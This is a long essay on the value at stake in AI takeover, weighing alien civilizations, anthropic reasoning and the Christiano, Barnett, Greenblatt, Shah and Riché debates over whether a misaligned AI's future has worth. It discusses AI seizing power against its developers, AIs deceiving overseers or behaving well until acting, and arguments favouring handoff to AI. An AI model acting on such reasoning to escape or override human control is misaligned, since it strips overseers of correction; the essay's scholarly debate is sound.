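The self-indication assumption also favors universes full of civilizations that never leave home, because observers like us would be most numerous where nobody had taken their planets before they evolved. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, show that the assumption therefore lowers both the chance that a civilization like ours survives to expand and the expected speed of expansion. They regard this as a prediction that surveys of the sky could test. Finnveden mostly sets such universes aside by giving civilizations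 at least a one-in-ten-thousand chance of expanding. That seems reasonable for the question here, because if practically nobody ever expands, neither would humans or an AI from Earth, and the distant galaxies would stay empty whatever we do.

### Are aliens the reason we are early?

Hanson and colleagues start instead from when we appeared. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times as long. If planets around those stars can support advanced life, most of the universe's opportunities for it are still to come, which makes it odd that we are here already.

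The puzzle gets much worse if evolution has to pass several hard steps, each of which usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of getting through n such steps in a time T is roughly proportional to Tⁿ. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as a middle value for n, which makes a planet habitable for 50 billion years a million (10⁶) times as likely to produce advanced life as one habitable for 5 billion. They calculate that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

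Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival this way: if expansionist civilizations will soon fill the universe, species that would have evolved later never get the chance, so any that do evolve must come early, as we did. Their model has three parameters. They estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history, the birth rate of expansionist civilizations from when we appeared, and the speed of expansion from the fact that we don't see any. They conclude that such civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. They don't calculate how much of the space we could have settled would go to aliens if we never expanded, but in a universe that fills up completely it would be close to 100%.

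Alternatively, planets around small, long-lived stars may be bad places for life, perhaps because of flares or because one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this matters only if advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. Many planets seem to be covered in ocean, for example, where most of these problems would matter little. Kipping also cites a forceful 2025 challenge by Mills and colleagues to the hard-steps model itself, and has built a model that does without it.

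The most detailed check is Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). Tristan Cook rebuilt the model, added uncertainty about factors such as the habitability of long-lived planets, and ran it under several theories of how to reason from our existence. With self-indication, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was below 0.1%. With self-sampling among civilizations at our stage, which Hanson and colleagues implicitly use, it was about 85%, or between 64% and 92% depending on how optimistic the starting assumptions were.

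Cook used what was meant to be the same reasoning but did not reproduce the 2021 result. Self-sampling favours universes in which we are typical. We could be typical because aliens fill space, but it is simpler to suppose that long-lived planets are barren, in which case we are not surprisingly early. Cook also thinks that Hanson and colleagues changed reference class partway through. They estimated the number of hard steps by comparing us with observers on planets that last about as long as Earth, among whom we aren't especially early. They then judged our earliness against all civilizations, including those on long-lived planets. If they had used the larger group throughout, our early date would have been evidence for fewer hard steps or for shorter-lived habitats.

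This objection seems strong to me, although it makes the answer depend on an open scientific question. When Cook assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, with very broad starting assumptions about everything else, self-sampling gave only a 59% chance that we are alone. That figure assumes we know that no aliens are in view. If we know only that we aren't inside alien territory, the chance is 40%. Learning whether planets around red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars, can support advanced life would therefore change the estimate a great deal for people who use self-sampling, but little for those who accept self-indication.

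### Acting as if aliens are common

Someone can reject self-indication and still have reason to act as if s were high. Causal decision theory judges an act by its effects. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, counting what it reveals about the choices of similar agents. The two come apart in a universe large enough to contain exact copies of us, since whatever we decide, the copies decide as well. (By one estimate that Cook cites, your nearest copy is about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away.)

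Suppose it is equally likely that a vast stretch of the universe contains a thousand copies of our civilization or only one. An evidential decision theorist who cares about total welfare still thinks each case is 50% likely, but gives the first a thousand times the weight because a good decision there does a thousand times as much good. The self-indication assumption recommends the same acts because it makes the first case a thousand times as likely as the second. This agreement depends on caring about total welfare. For someone who cares about average welfare, Cook finds that about 89% of the weight falls on universes where we are alone.

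The average of s used in the formulas should also weight each universe by how much territory Earth's civilization would get there. For example, there might be two equally likely universes. In the crowded one, Earth would get 1% of the reachable universe, and aliens would take all of that 1% in our absence. In the empty one, Earth would get everything and aliens would take nothing. The simple average of s is 50%, but aliens would take only about 1% of the total that Earth would get across the two universes.

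Riché estimated this share in 2025 using the earlier results. On Cook's model, which Riché considers the best guess, other civilizations would recover 84% of the resources that Earth's civilization would have used. Riché got this figure by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs, so it is imprecise. The conservative estimate, based on Finnveden's work, is 64%. Both estimates treat our choices as also being the choices of our exact copies. If one ignores the copies and also makes no self-indication update, Riché puts the share at no more than 50% on Cook's assumptions and no more than 1% on Finnveden's. I wouldn't read the 1% as a forecast, because Finnveden chose a low starting chance of life to show that the later updates could outweigh it.

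The table applies these shares to the earlier example, in which aliens have a relative value of 0.7 and misaligned AI 0.2. Averting takeover gains 0.8 in every row.

| Basis for the estimate | Alien share | Averting extinction | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook's model, self-indication, not weighted by territory | 90% | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Cook's model, counting copies | 84% | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Finnveden's model, counting copies | 64% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
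| Cook's model, causal effects only | at most 50% | at least 0.65 | at most 0.15 |
| Finnveden's model, causal effects only | at most 1% | at least 0.99 | at most −0.19 |

Containment turns negative in the last row, where the alien share is far below the break-even point of about 29%.

The low figures require rejecting both self-indication and giving weight to the copies. Riché presents them as the figures for people who accept causal decision theory, but a causal decision theorist who accepts self-indication believes that civilizations are common, and so arrives at a high share without giving the copies any weight.

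Riché thinks the 84% would rise if our choices are also evidence about civilizations that merely resemble ours, or if another species on Earth might expand after we are gone. It would fall if resources run down before aliens arrive, which could take tens of billions of years, by which time many stars would have burned out. With a rough adjustment for this, Riché gets 79%.

Riché also argues that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should mostly follow the evidential one. Evidential decision theory takes our copies' choices into account, so if we have an enormous number of copies, far more is at stake under that theory, and even a modest credence in it would dominate the calculation. Riché concedes that this argument is not fully rigorous, and I find it the weakest step. It assumes that we can add up stakes across rival decision theories on a common scale, which allows a theory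 that is probably false to determine the result because the stakes under it are so large. Someone who rejects both this method and self-indication has no clear reason to use 84%, and may reasonably work with a share below one half.

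## Would a civilization run by misaligned AI have any value?

The gain from averting takeover is 1 − m regardless of how much space aliens would take, so the dispute is about m, the value of an AI-run future relative to a human-run one. The simplest view is that m is zero. People who hold this view often picture a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn everything it can reach into paperclips. A more realistic AI might have more complex aims, and people disagree about whether it would then produce anything of value and how much better humans would do.

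### Christiano's good successors

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs, if any, we should be content to see inherit the universe. Some people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thought this feeling came from comparing AI to children, and that comparing it to corporations was just as reasonable. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and pursuing some strange analogue of profit. That might be valuable in itself, but it isn't obviously so. He considered neither comparison accurate and wanted only to show that a good result isn't guaranteed.

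Christiano also separated an AI's welfare from its aims. If an AI is conscious, people shouldn't mistreat it, but it doesn't follow that the AI would use a galaxy well. For the long-run future, the aims matter much more because they determine what happens to all the resources. He feared that compassionate people would confuse the two, especially once companies can build AI optimized to seem sympathetic. A PepsiCo-like AI might be better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted it would look like a monster. He also acknowledged the opposite risk, because humans can be terrible to creatures that deserve sympathy.

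Many of Christiano's colleagues held that no unaligned AI could be a good successor, and he also disagreed with them. His main argument was the golden rule. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth harm the people of Alpha Centauri, even if the Alpha Centaurians could never retaliate, and a new kind of AI is in a similar position. If alignment is very hard, refusing to build any unaligned AI could seriously risk extinction or an AI that nobody would be happy with. A good cosmic citizen might then prefer to hand control to an alien mind. The argument is strongest if humanity and the AI resemble random draws from the same pool of possible civilizations, so that only luck decided which one built the other.

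He illustrated this with a plan he called implausible and "completely insane". Humans would simulate evolution on an Earth-like planet, restart it until a civilization appeared, then show its members the real world and give them control. If every civilization did this, each would lose its own planet and gain another inside someone else's simulation, which seems better for everyone than each running a 10% risk of extinction. To stop selfish civilizations from exploiting the rest, the builders would first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer in their place. One commenter doubted that anyone could predict aliens so well, and thought doing so might be as hard as alignment. Even if nobody could carry out the plan, it makes it hard to believe that a future is worthless just because humans don't control it. But it gives much less reason to value a future run by the AIs that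 companies actually build, because those AIs don't evolve on simulated planets.

Christiano counted an AI as a good successor only if he would prefer giving it control to a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor needs m above 0.9. If aliens would fill the gap after extinction, the gamble is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × s·a, so with s and a both at 0.7 the threshold rises to about 0.95. An AI could fall well short of this and still run a civilization of considerable value. Christiano guessed, very tentatively, that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing to build aligned AI.

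He would still choose aligned AI over an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, because humans who keep control can think for longer and hand over the universe later, but they couldn't undo a handover.

One reader thought even a universe of paperclips would not be so bad, since humanity would at least have left a permanent mark. Christiano answered that if such a universe were halfway in value between extinction and flourishing, avoiding it would still be nearly as important.

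### Is a good successor just an aligned AI?

Another reader thought the idea was confused. They argued that anyone willing to give the universe to a simulated civilization must expect its values to be fairly close to their own. In that case, they said, the civilization is aligned even if nobody designed it to be.

Christiano was using "aligned" in a narrower sense, in which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An AI that buys someone apples because it wrongly thinks they prefer apples to oranges is still aligned. The simulated civilization isn't trying to do what its makers want. The reader agreed that this cleared up the confusion, but still held that an AI's moral worth depends on what it actually does.

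That seems right, and Christiano can agree with it. Anyone who judges a future good applies some standard, so an AI-run future can be good only if it meets that standard to some degree. But the standard can be broad. As the same reader said, we can value another being's pleasure without enjoying the same things, and its love without loving the same people. Meeting such a standard is also different from pleasing whoever built the AI. An AI that faithfully serves a cruel dictator is aligned with the dictator, and an AI that defies a reckless company might be misaligned and do good. So calling an AI misaligned doesn't settle the value of m.

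### Barnett's case for neutrality

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, went further in 2024. He argued that alignment work might be roughly neutral from a total utilitarian point of view, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare. He thought it was clearly good for people alive today, who want AI to do what they want, and for anyone who values the human species for its own sake. He objected to using Bostrom's astronomical waste argument to justify delaying AI, because he thought people who do this confuse the end of civilization with the replacement of humans by another form of life.

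A total utilitarian doesn't care whose preferences are satisfied. Alignment changes what AIs want, but AIs in control of the universe would presumably satisfy their preferences whether or not they were aligned. So to favour alignment, the utilitarian needs some further reason to expect it to produce more welfare. Aligned AIs may be more likely to be conscious, or more likely to want to fill the universe with happy conscious beings, but Barnett found both reasons weak.

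He observed that few humans are total utilitarians, and that when people bring conscious creatures into existence, they often do so for some other purpose, as when they raise animals for meat. Many common intuitions also conflict with utilitarianism. Most people would rather keep wild habitats natural than intervene to help the animals in them, and he knew of no country that had proposed truly radical measures to raise its birth rate. AIs that cared less about nature might build data centers on protected land and run huge numbers of conscious minds there.

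Barnett expected humans with aligned AI to spend their new wealth mostly on themselves. In an earlier essay, he cited a breakdown of typical American household spending in 2019, in which gifts and charity made up only 3.1%. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, but it isn't obvious that they give away a larger share. Most keep eating meat even if they dislike animal suffering, because stopping would mean giving up something they enjoy. Barnett thinks that when humans settle space, they will do it for a return on their investment. Whether the AIs doing the work are conscious would then depend mainly on whether conscious workers are more efficient, which should be much the same under human or AI control. Humans also seem to want small populations with high incomes, so an AI civilization might contain more beings.

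A reader asked what selfish consumption would look like in a million years. People might satisfy their selfish desires fairly easily once they were rich enough, leaving most resources to moral aims, which can absorb any amount. Barnett replied that it's very unclear whether selfish desires can be satisfied in this way. The historical record of charity supports his caution, but it covers only people who could still easily find something to buy for themselves, and none who had a galaxy's worth of resources.

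Finally, Barnett argued that even an AI that doesn't share human preferences will probably have absorbed human concepts, because companies train their models largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is valuable. An odd goal could still lead to something valuable. Wanting a luxury watch seems no nobler than wanting a paperclip, but a person may enjoy getting the watch, and conscious paperclip makers might enjoy their work. Barnett conceded that there are weak reasons to expect humans to be more utilitarian than unaligned AIs, but he still put the chance that alignment work does harm by utilitarian standards above 30%.

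### How much depends on consciousness?

If only conscious experience matters, a universe of unconscious machines has no value. It might still have some under preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied preferences. The chance that AI can be conscious therefore has some bearing on m.

Barnett thinks consciousness probably arises in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, yet our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different nervous systems, it can't depend on a rare accident. The main theories also tend to describe consciousness in terms of information processing that machines could do. According to global workspace theory, for instance, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its specialized systems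 at once, and a computer could have the same structure.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that octopuses and humans are both products of evolution, which worked under constraints that AI developers don't face. A brain has to learn and act at the same time with the same tissue, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to solve that problem. In the usual way of training AI, a separate procedure scores the model's output and then adjusts the model. The model never receives the score as an input, so it's hard to see how it could feel the score as a reward or a punishment. Shah gave about a 20% chance to something like this being right, and called the number "very made-up". That is a reason to doubt Barnett's view, but it leaves a good deal of room for conscious AI.

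A commenter who sympathized with Barnett suggested that many people expect an AI-run future to have no value because they think of intelligence as only the ability to optimize. On that view, joy, curiosity and friendship are things humans optimize for and play no part in optimizing itself, so an AI could have the ability without any of them. If that view is wrong, an AI civilization might be as varied as ours. The commenter worried more about the AIs' work than about their consumption, because fear and stress might be useful to a working mind.

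But whether the AI that takes over is conscious may matter less than it seems. It could fill the galaxies with happy people without being conscious itself, if that were its aim, or with unconscious factories despite being conscious. A superintelligent civilization could also redesign its workers many times over, so knowing whether the first AI to seize power was conscious would reveal little about the minds that exist a billion years later. Those minds would depend mostly on what somebody wants them to be like, or on which designs take the fewest resources if nobody cares.

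### Deliberate good and by-products

Ryan Greenblatt's reply to Barnett centers on where value comes from. He expects the vast majority of it to come from people deliberately trying to create it, and very little from the by-products of economic activity. A computer used to run the best possible lives could produce far more welfare than the same computer doing paid work that happens to involve some experience. Christiano argued similarly in 2018 that if an AI wants some kind of object to exist, and these objects turn out to be conscious and happy, the universe probably still won't contain much happiness, because nobody is optimizing for it.

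The size of this effect matters a great deal, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose ordinary economic use of resources produces one unit of value, and humans devote 10% of their resources to doing good deliberately. The table gives the resulting m for an AI that devotes nothing to this purpose and for one that devotes 1%.

| Share that AI devotes to doing good | Deliberate use is twice as good | Deliberate use is 1,000 times as good |
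|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.11 |

If deliberate effort is only twice as productive, Barnett is nearly right that it doesn't matter who is in charge. If it is a thousand times as productive, the result is the one Stein-Perlman described, and the small share that goes to doing good determines almost the whole outcome. General selfishness, in humans or in AIs, makes little difference to the comparison because, as Greenblatt argued, it affects both sides about equally.

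Barnett objected that happiness counts the same whatever the motive behind it, so an AI that makes itself blissful for selfish reasons adds as much welfare as one that makes another AI blissful out of kindness. Greenblatt agreed that selfish happiness counts, but thought there would be too little of it. He argued that some ten billion humans who cared only about their own enjoyment could efficiently use only a tiny part of the reachable universe. To turn the rest into welfare, they would have to create new beings, which people do mostly for altruistic reasons. He also thought that current training methods tend to produce AIs that want certain outcomes in the world and have no particular desire for experiences of their own.

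Greenblatt has the stronger argument on numbers, at least for humans. A selfish AI that could copy itself freely, and counted the copies as itself, could fill a galaxy with its own happiness, but Barnett's argument works only if the AI wants to do so.

It is harder to show that humans would devote more to the good than AIs would. Greenblatt pointed out that the richest people already give large parts of their wealth to what they describe as altruism, and he expects that share to grow. A small minority of altruists might also be enough. Suppose people with 10% of the wealth care about doing as much good as possible, while the rest compete for status. The status seekers might bid for land on Earth and the most beautiful stars, leaving the altruists to buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply. Greenblatt also expects humans who reflect carefully to end up with views fairly similar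 to his own, and AIs to end up further away. Barnett asked why humans should be more inclined to reflect. Greenblatt didn't fully answer, having said at the outset that he wasn't making the positive case for human control.

Shah offered a simpler argument. Suppose a million sets of values could be built from human moral concepts, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. Under human control, your values get one thousandth of the weight. An unaligned AI has values drawn at random from the same million, so yours get one millionth on average. Anyone whose values are in the present mixture therefore does better by keeping it than by drawing a new one. Utilitarians know that their values are in the mixture, because some humans are utilitarians.

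Barnett replied that the same reasoning should make us fear our grandchildren, since every generation replaces the last and human values also change. Utilitarianism barely existed as a doctrine 500 or 1,000 years ago. Shah said he would worry about descendants who saw glory only in war, but that he shares far more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI. Utilitarianism may also depend on that background. Humans probably arrived at it partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and an AI might have none of these. Barnett suggested that AIs might also lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism. Shah answered that they might lack the intuitions that support it too, in which case they wouldn't be utilitarians.

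Shah's argument gives a reason to favour human control, but his thousand-to-one ratio comes from assuming that an AI is equally likely to end up with any values that human concepts allow. Training on human data should make an AI more likely to adopt values that many humans hold, which would make the ratio much smaller.

### A narrow target for humans too

If most value comes from deliberate effort, it matters how precisely that effort has to be directed. In the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best achievable one. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live free and wonderfully happy lives, with no war and almost no suffering among animals or digital minds. On many moral views, even this would fall far short of the best. For example, it could be too small, since a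 galaxy full of flourishing people might be billions of times more valuable than a single solar system full of them.

Other errors would be harder to notice. Digital minds may come to vastly outnumber biological ones, and a society that treated them as property could lose most of its potential value without anyone with political power objecting. People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Lives of permanent bliss without friendship or knowledge might be ideal if only experience matters, but nearly worthless if other things matter too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest thinking of the future's value as the product of many such factors. If there are five factors, each at 60% of its best level, the product is about 8% of its maximum.

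A misaligned AI that kept most of our values but had a wrong idea of welfare could lose nearly all the value the future could have. Humans could make the same mistake, and their record isn't reassuring. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering caused by animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

Even if few possible futures are valuable, humans could still reach one by aiming for it, much as engineers found the few arrangements of metal that fly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is fairly pessimistic about this. People today agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may break down as technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly. People who start with nearly the same values can end up with very different ones if they reflect for long enough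 in slightly different directions, and superintelligent advisers wouldn't necessarily restore agreement. The essay is more hopeful about trade and compromise between groups, some of which care about what is good.

The essay's doubts about agreement weaken Greenblatt's expectation that thoughtful humans will largely agree, but they also lower the standard that AI has to meet. The essay puts the average future in which humanity survives at 5% to 10% of the best achievable, so an AI-run future at 1% of the best would be worth 10% to 20% as much (an m of 0.1 to 0.2). Compromise still helps the human side, because at least one of many groups with different values is more likely to have the right aim than a single AI is. A group of AIs with varied aims could share this advantage.

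A future can be good even if it achieves only a small percentage of the value of the best possible one. As a comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, the joy and freedom in such a world would be real, and could far exceed all the good that humanity has achieved so far. Similarly, an AI-run future might be far better than the present world and still waste most of the value the universe could have held.

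*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that humans shouldn't stay in charge forever, because AIs that think carefully about ethics, and change their values when they find good reasons, would make far better decisions than we do. The blogger expects humans left to themselves to think little about what is best, and often not to act on it when they know. On this view the ideal future is run by AI, and if an AI of this kind did take over, m could be well above 1. But the essay recommends handing over only after strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming and long testing on less important decisions, and a hostile takeover would skip both steps.

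### What does a takeover reveal about the AI?

Barnett's view of unaligned AI is hopeful partly because of how he defines it. He means any AI that doesn't share the preferences of its makers or users, and he compares it to an employee, who wants different things from the employer and so has to be paid, but is usually cooperative and fits into the surrounding culture. Shah remarked that if unaligned AI is like that, we would have been pretty successful with alignment. An AI that seizes power against its makers' intentions is far from typical of the AIs Barnett describes, since few employees overthrow their company.

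Greenblatt had raised this point in an earlier exchange with Barnett, arguing that because developers will try to give AI good values, an AI takeover would be strong evidence that they failed. He gave an example that is deliberately somewhat worse than the typical case he expects. A company trains an AI on the equivalent of 100 million years of predicting low-quality text, then strongly selects for results, which favours AIs that trick their overseers and pursue reward ruthlessly. He would trust current Western governments, and even the AI companies, over the motives this process produces.

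Barnett didn't think the evidence was strong. He argued that evolution and culture also reward deception, and that a human who became world dictator might act quite differently from what they had promised. He expects developers to catch the worst forms of deception through testing. He also doubts that an AI's ruthlessness is a good guide to its value as a successor, given how ruthless humans can be about survival and status.

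How strongly a takeover indicates bad values depends on how often AIs with good values would also take over. Suppose 90% of powerful AIs have decent values and 10% have bad ones, and that half of the bad ones take over. If 1% of the decent ones also do, about 85% of takeovers are by AIs with bad values. If 25% of the decent ones do, perhaps because they are convinced they would govern better than humans, the figure is only about 18%. The first case seems more likely to me, since most ideas of decency include some respect for other people's right to govern themselves. Still, bad values in this sense could range from wanting only paperclips to wanting something quite good with no humans in charge of it. The selection argument is therefore a reason to lower m, but it doesn't show that m is near zero.

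Observations of current AI models do little to narrow this down. In 2024 Barnett guessed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was already more utilitarian than the average person. Bentham's Bulldog, like Forethought's essay on human takeover, finds current models nicer than people. These are impressions of how models behave in conversation, where companies train them to be pleasant. An AI planning a takeover would have strong reason to behave just as well until it acted. Shah also noted that if developers' pressure makes models "inhumanly altruistic", in Barnett's phrase, that altruism is itself a difference from humans and isn't guaranteed to last.

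Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that today's models lack consistent preferences over time, and counts this as a reason not to hand over power yet. If that's right, their values may be too unsettled for anyone to predict what they would do with a galaxy. A system able to take over would probably need steadier aims, which it would acquire through training that hasn't happened yet.

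## Would an alien civilization make good use of the resources?

The gains from averting extinction and from containment both depend on s·a, the alien share multiplied by the relative value of an alien-run future. Astronomy provides some evidence about s, but our own species is the only technological one we can study to estimate a.

In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming...* (2025), Maxime Riché guesses that other expansionist civilizations would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as Earth's. Riché gives a 50% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.90 and 1.05, and an 80% chance that it lies between 0.25 and 2. For calculations, Riché uses a ratio of 0.9 and multiplies it by an alien share of 84%, concluding that about 75% of the value would survive if nobody from Earth expanded. Riché counts anything Earth sends into space, including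 a misaligned AI, as Earth's civilization, so the ratio is not yet a value for *a*.

Riché gives two arguments for a ratio near 1: the founders of expansionist civilizations are probably much alike, and we know too little about the distant future to predict the effects of their remaining differences.

### Do the same kinds of founders always win?

Riché describes the history of an expansionist civilization as a series of contests in which the winner takes nearly everything. Kinds of chemistry compete first. Estimates of how readily life produces a civilization span dozens of orders of magnitude, so the fastest chemistry probably beats the next by a huge margin and fills most of the space before its rivals appear. Riché expects carbon and water to win. Planets compete next, which favours those that stay habitable for billions of years. Species then compete, which favours large-brained social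 predators that live on land and learn well from one another. After that, regions compete, then countries, then technology companies.

In the last contest, individuals compete for influence over the first superintelligent AI. Riché thinks there might be between ten and ten thousand winners on Earth. They would tend to be clever, wealthy, ambitious and good at working in teams, and the winners in alien civilizations would resemble them.

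The argument is more convincing for the early contests than for the late ones. Chemistry works the same way everywhere, but the contests between countries and companies look like a summary of Earth's last few centuries, and we can't tell from one history which of its features every civilization must share. Riché also made only the case for similarity and left the case against it for later.

Even if the founders share these traits, they might use the resources differently, because the traits mostly concern ability. Of two equally clever, rich and ambitious founders, one might fill a galaxy with flourishing people and the other with monuments. Civilizations would converge on the same result only if something rewarded it. As Forethought notes, flight evolved in animals more than once, and it did so because natural selection rewarded it. It's hard to see what would reward a civilization for using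 a galaxy well once it had no rivals there.

### Is ignorance a reason to rate two civilizations equal?

Riché's second argument starts from the mediocrity principle. If nothing we know distinguishes our civilization from others, we should expect about the same from all of them. Humans may well be unusual in some respects, but Riché doubts that we can tell what those differences would lead to, because nobody understands consciousness, knows which goals are best, or can predict a chaotic process over billions of years.

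Some made-up numbers show how this could produce a ratio like Riché's. Suppose a typical civilization has a 10% chance of a very good future, and unusual compassion would raise ours to 20% if the character of a civilization's founders still mattered after a billion years. If there is only a 5% chance that it still matters, our overall chance is 10.5%, so the aliens' 10% is about 95% as good.

But this works only because the possible advantage is modest. If very good futures are a narrow target, a civilization that isn't aiming at one might have a 0.1% chance of reaching it, and one that is might have a 10% chance. Suppose our compassion would make us aim at one if the founders' character matters, and there is again a 5% chance that it does. Our overall chance is then about 0.6%, and the aliens' 0.1% is only about 17% of that. A large enough possible advantage can therefore matter even when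 it is unlikely to be real, unless aliens are equally likely to have an advantage of the same size.

One commenter found it hard to reconcile the mediocrity principle with the belief that people can improve the future. Suppose Earth's civilization has an expected value of V, which a great effort could raise to V+ and a great blunder could lower to V−. It seems arbitrary to assign aliens V rather than V+ or V−. The commenter preferred to ask how our prospects compare with those of a randomly chosen civilization, and saw no reason why they had to be about the same.

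Riché replied that the choice hardly matters if the values are within about 1% of each other, as they may be while we know so little about the effects of our actions. This is hard to reconcile with Riché's own model, in which Earth's civilization is worth 1 if its AI is aligned and 0 if it isn't. In that model, even a modest reason to think humanity is better or worse at alignment than other civilizations would move the ratio of the values well away from 1.

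Another commenter rejected the similarity hypothesis because people can steer the human future towards what they judge best, but can't steer an alien one. Riché answered that the hypothesis compares average values, regardless of who can influence them. This seems right, since aliens presumably have reformers too, whose efforts count towards the alien average as ours do towards the human one.

### Equal by whose standard?

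When a reader asked whether the argument requires a standard of value that isn't specifically human, Riché said that it does. The standard is whatever the objective moral facts turn out to be, if there are any. Otherwise, an impartial person should treat the values of different species symmetrically, so someone who values a thing only because humans value it should also value things that aliens value only because their own species does.

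Treating all value systems alike goes beyond what impartiality usually means. An impartial utilitarian counts an alien's happiness as much as a human's, but needn't give any weight to an alien's wish to cover planets with geometric patterns. If the aliens cared about the patterns and not about happiness, the utilitarian would rate their civilization poorly without being biased against aliens. Treating all value systems alike removes one of the main ways a human-directed future could be better, so the ratio is close to 1 partly because of the standard chosen.

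In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché accepts that the similarity hypothesis could fail for people who care only about their own values, if alien values vary more widely than human ones and humanity manages to align its AI. Riché also quotes earlier writers who leaned toward this view. Lukas Finnveden wrote in 2019 that if there are no objective moral facts, a human should expect other humans to share their values more often than aliens do, although goals might converge to some extent. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that what we would want after careful reflection probably depends in part on human culture and the structure of the human brain, and concluded that we should prefer that humans or their descendants settle space.

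How much this lowers *a* depends on how likely convergence is. Suppose there is an 80% chance that thoughtful species arrive at the same values, which would make aliens as good as humans, and that otherwise aliens are worth 0.1 times as much. The average is 0.82, which justifies a preference for humans, but aliens would still recover most of the value in the space they take. If the chance of convergence is only 20%, the average falls to 0.28.

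### The values that spread fastest

Humans and aliens could also end up alike because the same process filtered both. Jim Buhler (2023), in *What values will control the Future?*, a series of posts, argues that some values encourage expansion more than others, so the civilizations and AIs that control the most space will tend to hold those values whatever species they came from. Buhler calls this the Grabby Values Selection Thesis. A civilization that wants to spread for its own sake should claim more than one that worries about polluting space, for example. (Buhler also expects the process to select against concern for suffering.)

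Buhler expects this selection to be much stronger within a civilization than between civilizations. Two factions that start from the same planet compete for the same stars, so if one spends a million years considering whether to expand, the other reaches all of them first. But suppose two civilizations start a billion light years apart and both expand at close to the speed of light. If one waits a million years, it loses very little, because the border between them moves only half a million light years closer to it, or about 0.1% of the border's distance from either home.

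The stronger kind of selection works only if values can keep changing. If a civilization fixes its values before it expands, perhaps by building an AI that enforces them, the eager factions can't crowd out the rest. Otherwise, this selection could continue for a very long time. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that colonists far out on an expanding frontier would come to value mainly whatever keeps them at the front.

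The best objection is that almost anyone has a reason to expand first and pursue their real aims later. Carl Shulman made this point in 2012, comparing "locusts", which want only to spread, with beings who want as many people as possible to live rich and happy lives. The second group needs space just as much, so it should be nearly as quick to claim it. One commenter on Buhler's post thought selection was extremely weak between civilizations and fairly weak within them. The commenter added that the people now competing to control advanced AI seem more eager for power than average, but not drastically so. Buhler answered that the real race for space hasn't begun, and that once it does, a faction that insists on expanding safely could lose to one that doesn't, much as a cautious AI company could lose to a reckless one.

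The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the same worry in a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition with locusts. A commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage over attack in space, and guessed that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the value. But even if locusts couldn't seize settled space, they could reach the empty parts first.

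If selection within civilizations is strong, a is close to 1, but only because selection would push human and alien futures towards the same indifferent result. Selection could do the same to AIs. If several misaligned AIs shared power after a takeover and competed for space, their descendants would also come to value whatever spreads fastest, and m would move towards 1. Averting a takeover would then gain little, because the outcome would no longer depend on who started the expansion. Fixing values early would preserve the differences between founders, and therefore most of what is at stake in a takeover.

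### Is concern for others an accident?

The opposite view is that humans care about strangers and animals, as far as they do, because of peculiarities in how we evolved. In 2015 Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, asked what would happen if another species took our place. He thought bonobos might build a more compassionate civilization than ours, and chimpanzees or killer whales a less compassionate one. On balance he expected our replacements to be less compassionate, since humans value compassion a lot and a random species would probably value something else more.

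Tomasik noted that he was asking how compassionate aliens would be because humans are outliers in compassion. A species that prized tidiness would presumably ask how tidy aliens were, and would be right to expect most of them to be less tidy than itself. A species is likely to score above average on the standard it chooses. This is some evidence against rating aliens equal to humans, at least for anyone who doubts that all species would eventually choose the same standard.

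Biologists expect aliens to resemble us in some respects. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), Arik Kershenbaum argues that complex animals anywhere would face pressures like competition and predators, which limit the ways they could move, sense and communicate. The psychologists Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller asked in 2017 whether all intelligent life would share certain adaptations for searching, avoiding danger and signalling. Buhler cites both in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* (2023) as signs that research on alien values is feasible, and thinks it should be no harder than modelling how aliens spread. That may be too hopeful, since nothing limits what aliens might want as firmly as the speed of light limits how they spread.

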